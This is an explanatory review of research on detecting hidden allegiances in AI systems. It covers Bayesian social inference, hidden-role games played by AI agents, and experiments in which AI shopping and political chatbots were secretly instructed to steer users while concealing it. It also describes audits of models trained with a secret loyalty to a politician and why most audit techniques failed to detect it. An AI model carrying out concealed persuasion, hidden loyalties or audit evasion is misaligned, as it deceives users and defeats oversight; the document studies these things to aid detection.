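A purchasing assistant might favour V slightly or a great deal, whereas an alliance either exists or doesn't. In *Rational inferences about social valuation*, Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides (2023) tested whether people can infer how much someone cares about another person from just two choices.

In each round of their game, a partner chooses between taking one sum of money and giving the participant another sum. Participants saw two choices by each of ten partners, then estimated how likely that partner was to give in five further rounds. The researchers compared these estimates with those of an ideal observer, a model that uses Bayes' rule to infer how much weight the partner puts on the participant's welfare. Here are four of the partners, with the weight the ideal observer inferred for each.

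| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gave you $29 rather than take $29 | Gave you $96 rather than lose $15 | 1.53 |
| E | Gave you $35 rather than take $5 | Gave you $90 rather than take $9 | 1.04 |
| F | Took $50 rather than give you $29 | Took $10 rather than give you $6 | 0.36 |
| J | Took $1 rather than give you $35 | Took $59 rather than give you nothing | −0.49 |

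A and E each gave you $125 in total and passed up a net $14, so they are equally generous by a simple tally. But if partners never made mistakes, A's first choice would require a weight of at least 1, because A gave up a dollar for each dollar you received, while E's would require only 5/35, or about 0.14.

F and J also look alike on a tally, since each gained $60 and denied you $35. J refused to give up $1 for you to have $35, which suggests indifference or dislike. F's choices are compatible with any weight up to about 1.67, so they reveal very little. The ideal observer's estimate of this weight starts at 0.55 and falls only to 0.36 after F's selfish choices.

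Quillien and colleagues recruited 100 people online and 100 undergraduates. After exclusions, mostly for failing an attention check, they analysed answers from 63 of the online participants and 67 of the undergraduates. The average estimates correlated with the ideal observer's at 0.978 in the first study and 0.988 in the second. People's estimates were a little less extreme than the observer's, but they varied in the same way among the five generous partners and among the five selfish ones. A tally of dollars could not explain this variation.

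These figures are averages over more than 60 people. In the first study, the typical individual's correlation with the ideal observer was 0.86, which is still high for so little evidence. But an office with one reviewer would have to rely on one person's judgment rather than an average.

Anger also followed the inferred weight. Participants were angrier at J than at F, although both had cost them the same amount. Gratitude depended mostly on whether the partner had given them money at all. However, more than half of the gratitude ratings for generous partners were at the top of the scale, which left little room for differences.

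The same reasoning applies to the purchasing assistant's concern for V. Unless it made a mistake, an assistant that costs the office $29 to earn V $29 must value V's dollars about as highly as the office's, while one that costs the office $5 to earn V $35 may care about V only slightly. A reviewer should therefore focus more on what the office gave up for each dollar V gained than on V's total sales. The experiment suggests that people readily do this when shown both amounts.

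### Reading a relationship from a shared burrito

Outside such games, an action usually has several possible causes, and people have to weigh them against each other. Chen and colleagues studied how people do this in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 US participants. Participants read stories about two people who could share something, such as a burrito. The pair might walk away, cut it in half with a knife, or take bites from the same end. Participants rated their beliefs before and after learning what the pair did.

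The full model explains the pair's action by how much they want the burrito, how much effort each option takes, and how uncomfortable the contact is. Discomfort decreases as the relationship becomes more intimate. Chen and colleagues compared this model with two simpler versions. One leaves out discomfort, as earlier inverse-planning models did. The other includes only discomfort, so it treats close contact as a direct sign of a close relationship.

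Some participants knew the relationship and had to infer how much the pair wanted the food. They took sharing as stronger evidence of desire when the relationship was formal, since near-strangers would have to want a burrito badly to bite from the same one. They took walking away as stronger evidence of indifference when the pair were close. The version without discomfort could infer desire from the action, but its inferences barely changed with the relationship.

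Other participants knew how hungry the pair were and had to infer their relationship. They took biting from the same burrito as a sign of closeness, but a weaker sign if the pair were very hungry or the nearest knife was a long walk away. The discomfort-only version correctly inferred more closeness from more contact, but it couldn't account for hunger or the distance to the knife because it has no terms for them.

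In four of the experiments, the stories left out how much effort was involved, and participants inferred it along with the relationship or the desire. After reading that two people had bitten from the same burrito, participants thought it more likely both that the pair were close and that no knife was nearby. Only the full model reproduced this pattern.

Two of those four experiments replaced food with other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a sleeping bag or confiding the details of a breakup. The full model, using weights from the food stories, predicted people's average judgments in these two experiments with a correlation of 0.977. When Chen and colleagues fitted the weights to each experiment, the correlations were about 0.99 for both food and non-food stories.

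People disagreed much more than these averages suggest. Differences among people who read the same version of the same story accounted for 50% to 76% of the variation in ratings, depending on the experiment and the question.

The case for the full model also depends partly on the choice of measure. Chen and colleagues originally planned to judge the models mainly by how well they predicted individual ratings in stories left out of the fitting, but later made the correlation of averages their main measure. After examining the full model's errors, they also changed the model to give more weight to options relevant to the question. Under the original plan, the full model predicted individual ratings no better than the version without discomfort in two of the three experiments about desire. With the changes, it did better in all three, by small margins. The simpler models do miss some of what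 affects people's judgments, but accounting for it only modestly improves predictions of individual ratings.

A reviewer of the assistant's orders would need to weigh causes in the same way. Paying V's higher price is suspicious, but less so if the office needed the goods overnight and only V could deliver in time. People in Chen and colleagues' experiments made such allowances without being told to. However, the stories in those experiments included the relevant circumstances, and a purchase log may not record that an order was urgent.

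### Infants and the climber on the hill

If infants can tell helpers from hinderers, that would suggest the ability is a basic part of human social understanding. In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported that infants reached for a character that had helped a struggling climber up a hill more often than for one that had pushed it down. Critics pointed out that the climber bounced happily after it was helped, so infants might have liked the bouncing, but a later study without the bouncing still found the preference.

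A much larger test found no preference for helpers. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports a replication by 37 laboratories on five continents, which tested 1,018 infants and included 567 of them in the analysis, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. In the social version, 49.34% chose the helper. In a control version, in which the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other. *Correction to Infants Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) withdrew a secondary result about infants who had grown used to the display but left the conclusions unchanged.

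The replication is strong evidence against a large preference in the hill display at that age. *The Study of Early Social Evaluation* argues that the wider question doesn't depend on that one display. It cites evidence that infants and toddlers also evaluate physical harm, comforting and the sharing of resources, and show this in ways other than reaching. *Episode 32* of the podcast *It's Innate*, an interview with Hamlin, covers a 2025 study by Geraci, Surian, Tina and Hamlin in which five-day-old babies preferred helping events to hindering ones. Hamlin also describes recent trouble replicating classic findings in the laboratory, though not online.

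The failed replication removes the best-known support for the idea that people evaluate helpers from their first year. It doesn't settle whether infants recognise helping, since they might do so without preferring helpers. The results with adults don't depend on how early the ability develops.

### Matching people and being right

Ullman and colleagues scored their models against viewers' answers, not against a goal that Large really had. When the viewers and the inverse-planning model disagreed about the nudge, the experiment could not show which was correct. This is reasonable in a study of how people think, but an auditor needs to know whether the inference is true. Suppose the office's employees distrust any assistant that writes curt messages. A model that reproduced their suspicions perfectly would correlate with them at 1, but it would be useless for finding disloyal assistants if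 curtness were unrelated to loyalty.

Correlation also doesn't detect errors that affect every answer in the same way. Suppose the evidence supports probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3% that three assistants are loyal to V, and the employees estimate 30%, 60% and 90%. The correlation is 1, yet the employees would probably accuse at least two assistants that are almost certainly innocent.

A change that makes a model more human-like can make it a worse detector. Shum and colleagues improved their model's match with people by raising the prior on cooperation, but this would make its conclusions more accurate only where hunters actually cooperate that often. They also set β to 1 when participants answered with a slider and to 5 when participants picked a single move. β therefore partly reflected how participants answered and did not measure how reliably the hunters played.

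Quillien and colleagues come closer to testing whether people are right, because they compare people's estimates with a rational calculation. But the calculation needs a prior, and they took it from what participants expected of acquaintances. They had planned to use data on how people play the game, which matched participants' answers less well. Their result is good evidence that people update sensibly from their own expectations. Their experiment could not test whether those expectations are accurate, because a computer had generated the partners. Participants knew this and played for imaginary money. A test of accuracy would show participants two choices by a real person and check their estimates against that person's other five choices.

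All these experiments also give observers much of the information an investigator would have to discover. Quillien and colleagues' participants could see what every option was worth to both sides, whereas the office may not know V's margins. Ullman and colleagues' viewers had to pick one of four goals and could not answer that Large was lost or clumsy.

Viewers of the maze were also asked whether Large was helping Small, so they didn't have to work out whom Large was helping. Shum and colleagues' participants did have to identify allies, but from only three hunters, all of them on screen. An auditor may have to consider hundreds of possible beneficiaries, some of whom don't appear in the log.

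None of the agents in these studies had anything to hide. Large pushes Small in plain view, and the people in the stories eat their burrito without considering an observer. An assistant with a secret loyalty has a reason to favour V only when the purchase will look ordinary, so it may avoid the actions that reveal a helper in these scenes. To measure how well people detect concealed loyalties, researchers need agents with a known allegiance and a motive to hide it. Games with secret roles provide both.

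## Finding hidden allegiances in games with secret roles

In the board game *The Resistance: Avalon*, a minority of the players work against the rest. They hide this because the others will keep anyone they suspect out of important decisions. Everyone learns who they were when the game ends, so researchers can check an observer's conclusions.

### Six players, two traitors

In the simplest six-player version, four players are Good and two are Evil. The Evil players know each other, while Good players know only their own allegiance. There are up to five missions, for teams of two, three, four, three and four players. A leader proposes a team, the players discuss it, and all six vote. If a majority approves, each team member secretly chooses success or failure. Good players always choose success, and the mission fails if anyone chooses failure. Good wins after three successful missions, and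 Evil wins after three failed missions or five rejected proposals in a row.

At the start, a Good player knows that two of the other five players are Evil. There are ten possible pairs, and each player has a 40% chance of being Evil. Suppose Alice and Bob go on the first mission and it succeeds. If each Evil team member independently sabotages a mission 70% of the time, the probability that Alice is Evil falls to about 20%. But if Evil players always let the first mission succeed in order to win trust, the probability should stay at 40%. An observer therefore needs a good idea of how Evil players hide, as well as what they want.

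AI players use this tactic. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played a five-player version. At medium or high reasoning effort, Evil players let early missions succeed in 9 of 12 games. At low effort, they did so in none of six comparable games and in 27 of 76 other low-effort games.

One way to allow for such tactics is to work out how a traitor who wants to win would play. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, took this approach with DeepRole, an Avalon player whose reasoning closely resembles inverse planning. Two of the authors had also worked on Shum and colleagues' model of alliances among hunters who act openly. DeepRole considers all 60 ways of assigning the roles in a five-player game that includes two special roles:

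P(roles | public record) ∝ P(roles) × P(player 1's actions | roles) × … × P(player 5's actions | roles)

DeepRole also sets the probability of any impossible assignment to zero, such as one with no Evil player on a failed mission. The likelihoods come from strategies that DeepRole computes by repeatedly improving every player's play, so it expects Evil players to hide their role when that helps them win. An innocent-looking move is therefore only weak evidence that a player isn't Evil.

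DeepRole neither read nor wrote chat messages, but when it joined four human players online, its side won 60% of 80 games, compared with 48% for humans in all-human groups. In games that Good won on missions, DeepRole's beliefs quickly settled on the true traitors. When three missions failed, it was often because DeepRole had not identified the traitors.

### Reading the record and the talk

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) added conversation to this kind of inference. The paper's system, GRAIL, plays only as Good, in the six-player version above. It infers roles with a factor graph, a network that connects unknown quantities, here each player's role, to the rules and evidence that bear on them. One part of the graph enforces the rule that exactly two players are Evil. Other parts use a small neural network to estimate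 how likely each player is to be Evil, given the teams, votes and mission results so far. An algorithm then searches for the roles that best fit the rule and these estimates.

Rahimirad and colleagues trained GRAIL's neural network on about 104,000 records of past games, without the chat, but found that 2,500 to 5,000 games would have been enough. GRAIL therefore learns from games with known roles what traitors' records look like, whereas inverse planning derives this from the traitors' goals. Auditors have no comparable archive of AI systems known to have had secret loyalties.

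A language model reads the discussion and judges only whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same. GRAIL converts that judgement into a modest change in its prior for that player, with larger changes later in the game. After the first round, GRAIL approves a team only if it rates every member as more likely Good than Evil.

An example in the paper shows why the language model doesn't do all the reasoning. Two of five players are traitors. Alice and Bob's mission fails, and so does Carol and Dave's. Each team must have contained one traitor, so Eve, who was on neither team, must be Good. Each of the other four has a 50% chance of being Evil. Versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters failed to work out that Eve was Good. The answer quoted in the paper gives all five players a 50% chance of being Evil, which would imply 2.5 traitors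 on average. Larger models solved this puzzle but struggled in longer games.

In the human study, three copies of GRAIL and one human played as Good against two human traitors. The participants did not know that any of the players were AI systems. Good won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 when OpenAI's o4-mini replaced it. With so few games, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

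Votes on proposed teams measure inference more directly, because a player who approves a team is in effect predicting that it contains no traitor. GRAIL voted significantly better than both the human players and o4-mini. However, the humans were novices, and GRAIL had the benefit of all those past games.

GRAIL reached correct beliefs sooner when it used the players' discussion than when it ignored it. Against AI opponents, it was confident by the third round instead of the fourth or fifth. The discussion made more difference against humans, but GRAIL remained less certain of their roles. Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people hid their allegiance better than the language models did. Because the discussion helped GRAIL, an auditor has reason to read an assistant's messages and summaries as well as its list of purchases.

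An outside observer has less information than a player, who knows at least one role. *CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that eliminates impossible role assignments and weighs the players' claims about each other. Using only public evidence from human Avalon games, the program identified players' exact roles with at most 34% accuracy, compared with 27% for guessing. Identifying exact roles is harder than telling Good from Evil, but the small gain is discouraging for an auditor who has only the public record.

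### Do newer models do better?

The strongest current models can often identify traitors in written games. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 250 five-player games in which a Good investigator has to name the two traitors among the other four players. The mission results alone identify both traitors in only 12 games. Guessing among the pairs that those results allow would succeed about a third of the time, so an investigator has to use the dialogue to do much better.

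Claude Opus 5.5 named both traitors and nobody else in 18 of the 25 games kept for testing, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. Picking two of the four players at random would identify both traitors in about four games.

These games may be easier than real ones, because language models wrote most of the dialogue from instructions that specified each speaker's side and tactics. The traitors' lines may therefore contain clues that a real traitor would avoid. A small model that Saad and colleagues trained on this material solved 18 of the 25 games, but only 7 of 20 games played by humans. The human games were also harder in other ways, because they had an extra player and special roles.

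Weaker models do poorly in some games. *SocialGrid* (2026) reports that open models with 14 billion to 120 billion parameters identified an impostor 29.9% of the time, when random guessing would give 33%. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

A high win rate can also hide poor reasoning. In a similar game in *QUACK* (2026), GPT-5.5 won 81.1% of its games on the majority side, but 12.1% of its accusations were not supported by anything it had seen or heard from others. An office that used such a model to investigate its purchasing assistant would need to check the evidence for each accusation.

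Models are also becoming capable of playing the traitor well. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had several models play *Blood on the Clocktower*, another game with a hidden team. He describes them carrying out secret schemes together and reasoning together to expose such schemes.

### How much a careful traitor can hide

Any result against a particular set of traitors depends partly on how well they play. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) remove that dependence in *Hidden-Role Games* by calculating how often Good can win if both sides play as well as possible. They assume that Good chooses a strategy first and that Evil, knowing that strategy, chooses its best response.

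One example has two Good players and one Evil player. The three talk and then elect one of themselves, and the elected player's side wins. The Evil player can say whatever a Good player would. The discussion then reveals nothing, and Good wins at most two-thirds of the time, which is the rate it would get by electing someone at random.

Traitors in Avalon can imitate Good players in the same way, but they also have to sabotage three missions to win, and each sabotage leaves evidence. Yet when both sides play perfectly, Good wins only a third of six-player games without special roles, though it would win every game if the roles were public. GRAIL's team won 67% against human traitors, so those traitors probably played far from perfectly. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a similar system would catch a skilled traitor.

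Carminati and colleagues define the "price of hidden roles" as Good's success with public roles divided by its success with hidden ones. For six-player Avalon, the ratio is 3. Across all games with six players and two traitors, it can be as high as 15, the number of possible pairs of traitors. In the worst such game, Good can do no better than guess the pair at the start.

A well-informed insider changes the odds considerably. Some versions of Avalon include Merlin, a Good player who knows who the traitors are. Merlin has to be discreet, because Evil can still win at the end by guessing who Merlin is. Adding Merlin raises Good's share of wins from a third to three-quarters. For an AI with a secret loyalty, the insider might be an employee who saw someone alter the training data.

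The assumption that Evil knows Good's strategy is pessimistic, but important. If Evil had to choose its strategy before Good did, all the Good players could open the game by announcing a long password that no traitor could have guessed, which would immediately reveal who was on each side. An auditor can't use a password to identify a disloyal assistant, but tests will generally work better if neither the assistant nor anyone who might have tampered with it knows them in advance.

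### What the rules of the game give away

Avalon players also learn from the rules that there are exactly two traitors, which clears Eve in the example of the two failed missions. If each of the five players independently had a 40% chance of being Evil, the same two failures would leave Eve's chance at 40%. A company with five purchasing assistants doesn't know how many are disloyal. The most likely number is zero, but if all five run on the same model, a loyalty planted in that model could affect them all.

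The known number of traitors also makes each player a serious suspect from the start. The odds that a given player is a traitor are 2 to 3, so evidence that is 1.5 times as probable from a traitor as from a loyal player makes the odds even. An office that starts from odds of 1 to 1,000 would need evidence that is 1,000 times as probable from a traitor to reach even odds.

Players in Avalon know which side the traitors serve and only have to work out who at the table is a traitor. An auditor of a single AI assistant knows the suspect but has to work out whom it might secretly serve, and the list of candidates may be long. Even a perfect record at Avalon would therefore not show that an observer can name a hidden beneficiary.

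In the game, a failed mission always helps Evil and hurts Good, and Good players never cause one. So if a Good player goes on a two-person mission that fails, the partner must be Evil. The purchasing assistant's choices are weaker evidence, because an honest assistant buys vendor V's worse offer 27% of the time and one loyal to V buys it 73% of the time. If Good and Evil players caused failures at those rates, the failed mission would raise the probability that the partner is Evil from 40% to only 64%.

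Finally, traitors in Avalon have a deadline. They lose the missions if three succeed, so after two successes they have to sabotage every remaining mission. A secretly loyal assistant can behave honestly for years until an order matters enough to V. But the auditor has an advantage over an Avalon player, because Avalon roles change every game, while a planted loyalty can persist for as long as the office uses the same model. Evidence from thousands of orders can therefore add up if the loyalty affects enough of them.

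## Whether people notice that an AI adviser serves a sponsor

Avalon players know from the start that two other players are working against them. People who ask an AI shopping assistant for advice get no such warning, so they have to notice that something is wrong before they ask whom the assistant serves. Researchers have tested whether people notice by giving them AI advisers with a hidden purpose.

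### Choosing an e-book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report two preregistered experiments with 2,012 US residents who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one title from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it afterwards. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books that appeared as sponsored and promoted them in one of five ways:

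- Search placement put the sponsored books at the top of an ordinary results page.
- Chat placement had an AI assistant show five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and the catalogue's own descriptions.
- Persuasion had the assistant write the descriptions, with instructions to push shoppers strongly towards the sponsored book and never mention the sponsorship.
- Labelled persuasion openly put a "Sponsored" label on those books and warned participants beforehand that the assistant would promote some titles.
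- Concealed persuasion had the assistant steer shoppers subtly, with instructions to avoid raising suspicion.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked the books that the assistant or search page had seemed to favour. In the table, naming accuracy is the share of those picks that were sponsored. Overall detection extends this measure to all participants, scoring anyone who reported no bias as zero.

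| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Naming accuracy | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

A shopper choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Shoppers picked sponsored books about as often with a chat assistant as with a search page, but more than twice as often when the assistant was instructed to persuade them. The assistant ran on one of five frontier models of the time, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and the differences between the models were not statistically significant.

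The models chose their own tactics. They praised sponsored books in superlatives, tied them to the shopper's stated tastes, and described the other books with caveats or in one flat line. Shoppers were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the assistant criticised or neglected the others, though this is a correlation. A sponsor may need to supply little more than the goal. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), a randomised trial with 233 people, an agent with only a hidden objective swayed choices as much as one that also had established manipulation strategies.

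Concealment cut the sponsor's benefit by about half. The share of shoppers choosing a sponsored book was 41 percentage points above chance under unrestrained persuasion and 21 points above chance under concealment. Concealment also lowered the share of shoppers reporting bias almost to the level in the chat-placement group.

The stakes were low, which may have made people less watchful. After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1, and in every condition more than 60% did. Persuasion didn't make them more willing to swap. Once the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five points in the persuasion conditions. In the unlabelled version it fell from 38% to 32% or 33%, and the drops in the other two were similar. Someone buying a pension or a hospital scanner would presumably examine the advice more carefully, but might also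 find it harder to judge.

### Noticing and naming

Under persuasion, detection was low mainly because few shoppers noticed the bias. Fewer than a quarter reported any, but four-fifths of the books those shoppers named were sponsored. If they had named books perfectly, overall detection would have risen only from 17.9% to 22.3%. If everyone had noticed the bias and named books as well as this group did, it would have reached about 80%. Few shoppers noticed anything under concealment either, and about two-thirds of the books they named were sponsored.

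The naming figures come from small, self-selected groups of 90 people under persuasion and 59 under concealment, whose sessions may have been the most blatant. The survey never asked the other shoppers to guess, so some might also have picked the right book if asked. The measure also ignores omissions, so a shopper who saw three sponsored books and named only one would score 100%.

Suspicion alone is weak evidence. Shoppers were about twice as likely to report bias under persuasion as under chat placement. Under concealment they were only 1.4 times as likely, a difference from chat placement that could easily be chance. If an office started with odds of 1 to 1,000 that its purchasing assistant was disloyal, and a disloyal assistant would try to hide its loyalty, one employee's vague complaint would raise the odds to at most 1.4 to 1,000. These ratios are rough because every group saw some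 sponsored books and the experiments had no entirely neutral assistant for comparison.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and Calvano, 2024) had already reported that chatbots could shift consumers' preferences without their knowledge. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 179 people did everyday tasks with an ordinary chatbot, one that slipped in undisclosed advertising, or one that labelled its sponsored suggestions (described in AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, 2026). Even among those shown the labels, 49% noticed no ads.

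*Ads that Talk Back* also reports that participants generally noticed the products but did not necessarily think of them as advertising. A person can therefore miss the sponsor's influence either by overlooking the favoured product or by seeing it and taking it for ordinary advice. Paying closer attention would help only people who overlook the product.

### What one shopper could have worked out

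Suppose a shopper asks for a thriller. The assistant shows five, describes one at length as ideal for anyone who liked the last book the shopper mentioned, and is lukewarm about the rest. A sponsored assistant and an honest one that had found a good match would be about equally likely to do this, so a shopper who already strongly believed the assistant was honest has little reason to change their mind. Some of the failure to notice sponsorship in the e-book experiments may therefore have been reasonable.

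A shopper in a single session has no matched control, such as the same request with a different book sponsored. The researchers had asked participants not to look the books up, but checking facts would not have helped much, because provably false praise was rare and only about three percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others. Most of the steering was in emphasis, which a shopper cannot check against a catalogue.

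The shopper could test the assistant by changing the request. If the shopper now claims to hate everything the recommended book offers and the assistant still recommends it, the shopper's tastes probably didn't explain the first recommendation. Repeating the same request would be a weaker test. It might have worked in these experiments, because each new search chose the sponsored book at random. If the same five books came up, there was a four-in-five chance that the assistant would be enthusiastic about a different one. But a real sponsor would usually be the same both times, and the assistant's consistency would look like a settled opinion.

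### What many sessions would show

An investigator with hundreds of sessions is much better placed to detect sponsorship. Suppose one publisher has paid for promotion, each session shows one of its books among five, and customers of an honest assistant would choose that book 20% of the time. Suppose also that persuasion raises this rate to 61.2%, as in the experiment. Each choice of the publisher's book then triples the odds of sponsorship, and each choice of another book roughly halves them. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000, the investigator would need about 17 sessions on average to reach even odds. With concealment, which lowers the rate to 40.7%, it would take about 62.

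Shoppers' complaints could also serve as evidence, since people who notice bias are good at identifying the favored product. If each shopper who complained named one book, then at the experiment's rates, 100 sessions with a concealed sponsor would produce about 15 complaints, ten of them about the sponsor's book. If the assistant were honest and 11 shoppers still complained, naming books at random, only about two would name that publisher's book. Ten complaints about one publisher would be more than 2,000 times as probable with a sponsored assistant as with an honest one. An office could collect its employees' suspicions about the purchasing assistant in one place, even vague ones, and count how often each vendor is named.

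Both calculations assume that the publisher's books are no more attractive than the others. A publisher of bestsellers might get 40% of choices even if the assistant were honest, and a widely disliked publisher might attract complaints whatever the assistant did. The investigator would need to compare the same books with and without the suspected sponsorship, or at least before and after a suspected deal.

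In the actual experiments by Salvi and colleagues, the assistant's descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average than those of other books. Under concealment the gap was still 29 words, although the assistant had instructions to keep the lengths similar. An investigator could see that the assistant was treating books unequally, but a tally by author or publisher would show no consistent winner, because the experimenters sponsored books at random. An inverse-planning model that gave each publisher a welfare weight would estimate every weight at about zero, however strong the steering. The model would instead have to test the hypothesis that the assistant serves whichever book carries a certain mark.

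Choosing sponsored books at random is good experimental design because it ensures that they are no better than the rest. But it also removes the pattern that would normally expose a hidden beneficiary. In practice, advertising auctions could similarly produce a different sponsor for each query, and then only the platform selling the places would gain every time.

### From a book to whoever profits

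Participants only had to name books, which does not identify whom the adviser served. A sale benefits the book's author, its publisher and the shop, and any of them might have paid for the promotion. As with vendors that always gain together, an investigator could tell them apart only where their interests diverge, for instance when two shops sell the same title.

The survey also asked directly about bias and listed every book from the session as a possible answer. An employee reading a purchasing assistant's report gets neither the question nor the list. Participants also couldn't have found the true sponsor, because the researchers had invented the sponsorship. The 80% accuracy is therefore encouraging evidence that people can locate favouritism once they suspect it, but it does not measure whether they can trace it to its source.

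### Telling people what the adviser wants

If people don't notice an adviser's purpose, someone could tell them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this on political opinions. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults rated their support for one of 60 policies, talked with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated their support again. The chatbot's instructions were to persuade them with facts and evidence without revealing that goal.

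All participants used the same chatbot, and only the disclosure varied. One group received none. A second saw a card before the conversation, and a banner during it, stating that the content was AI-generated. For the third group, the card also warned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The card stated which position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its purpose. Participants had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds.

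Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, by 13.1 with the AI label, and by only 6.3 with the disclosure of intent. The AI label probably failed to reduce persuasion because even without it, 98% of people knew they had been talking to a chatbot. People who learned of the chatbot's intent argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't leave early.

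When asked at the end, 97.8% of the second group remembered the AI label, while 79.1% of the third remembered the disclosure of intent, which was the one that worked. Comparing the two groups, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure of intent reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those who remembered it, compared with 6.7 points across the whole group. The 8.6-point estimate assumes that the disclosure had no effect on anyone who didn't remember it.

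A more elaborate warning had a larger effect in another setting. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an AI that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. For some of them, an interface called DISARM marked manipulative passages during the conversation, named the tactics and explained what hidden incentive they might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the AI's objective. One of 12 people interviewed during development felt that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and DISARM's tags named what that person had half noticed. Because DISARM combined several features, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from revealing the incentive.

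### Why the "Sponsored" label did less

The label and warning in the e-book experiments reduced the share choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%. This removed about a seventh of the excess over the 20% expected by chance, whereas disclosing intent halved the chatbot's effect on opinions. This contrast is uncertain, partly because the researchers recruited the labelled group in a separate study, about two weeks after the unlabelled one. The 95% interval for the label's effect also runs from a reduction of 15 points to an increase of 4, so a useful reduction is still possible.

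Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers noticed which books were sponsored but did not use that information to judge the assistant's arguments. The disclosure of intent made that connection for people by stating what the chatbot was trying to do and how. The e-book shoppers were warned that the assistant would promote some titles, but not that it had been instructed to push them strongly towards those titles.

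The position of the label may also have mattered, because it marked the sponsored book, while the assistant did much of its steering in the descriptions of the other four. A shopper who discounted the praise for the labelled book might still have believed the assistant's doubts about the others. The assistant also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The cases also differ in what people had to lose. Most people would resent a chatbot that had orders to change their political views, but a sponsored novel may be good. Someone who sees the label and takes the book because it sounds appealing may have understood the label. Some people may also not regard openly labelled advertising as bias, which could explain why only 39.9% of the labelled group reported bias. Comparing a product label with a full disclosure of intent in the same shopping task would help to separate these explanations,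 but no experiment has yet done so.

The political disclosure did not name any organisation behind the campaign. People became more resistant once they knew the chatbot's aim, even though they didn't know whose interests it served. An office could likewise treat its assistant's advice more cautiously after learning that the assistant had instructions to favour certain vendors, before finding out who had arranged this.

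All these disclosures depended on researchers who knew the adviser's purpose and described it truthfully. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that real-world disclosure relies on what the company deploying the chatbot reports, and they want such statements to be binding and open to audit. Salvi and colleagues propose independent audits of the instructions that companies give their assistants. Such an audit could find a sponsor in those instructions but would miss a loyalty trained into the model itself.

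## Audits of models trained to favour someone secretly

To find a secret loyalty of that kind, auditors have to test the model itself. Lamerton and Roger measured how well such tests work on three models trained to favour the same politician, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. When a user with extreme views wanted to act in a way that would help the politician, each model encouraged the user in about 70% of 200 test conversations. When a similar user wanted to help a different politician, no model did so more than once in 100 conversations.

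### What the auditor knows beforehand

Lamerton and Roger compared auditors with five levels of knowledge. The last column gives the share of fixed tests that revealed the loyalty, as a range across the three models.

| Level | The auditor knows | The auditor still has to find | Tests that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | The objective | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | The politician, the activation condition and the behaviour | 0% |
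| 3 | The activation condition | The politician and the behaviour | 0% |
| 4 | The politician's name | The activation condition and the behaviour | 3% to 6% |
| 5 | Both the name and the condition | Only confirmation | 5% to 17% |

The fixed tests used five techniques. The auditor could ask the model directly about its loyalty, write the opening words of a confession for it to finish, or put such an opening in what looked like the model's private notes. The auditor could also drop the chat format and have the model continue a text, or let it write the user's messages as well as its own. The researchers ran ten prompts per technique, three times each on every model. An admission counted only if it gave the right politician, condition and behaviour, because models often invent secret loyalties in reply to leading questions.

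At each of the first three levels, all 150 tests of each model failed. Knowing the name helped more than knowing the condition. At level 4, the best result came from asking the medium model directly, which worked in 5 of 30 attempts (17%). On three further versions of that model, no technique worked more than once in 30 attempts at level 4.

Most of these tests try to elicit a confession and never give the model a chance to help the politician, so their failure is weak evidence about whether an auditor could infer the loyalty from the model's choices. Petri, an AI agent that audits models by playing the user in long conversations, came closer to testing that. It held 20 conversations with each model at each level. The loyal behaviour never appeared at the first three levels, even when Petri had a description of the condition. Presumably Petri did not combine the right kind of user with the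 right politician.

### Comparing one politician with others

At level 5, Petri drew out the loyal behaviour in 8 to 10 of its 20 conversations with each model. However, the small model gave similar answers in 70% of conversations before it was trained to be loyal, compared with 40% afterwards. It may have gone along with extreme requests regardless of who benefited. An auditor who compared only these two rates would have wrongly identified the original model as the loyal one.

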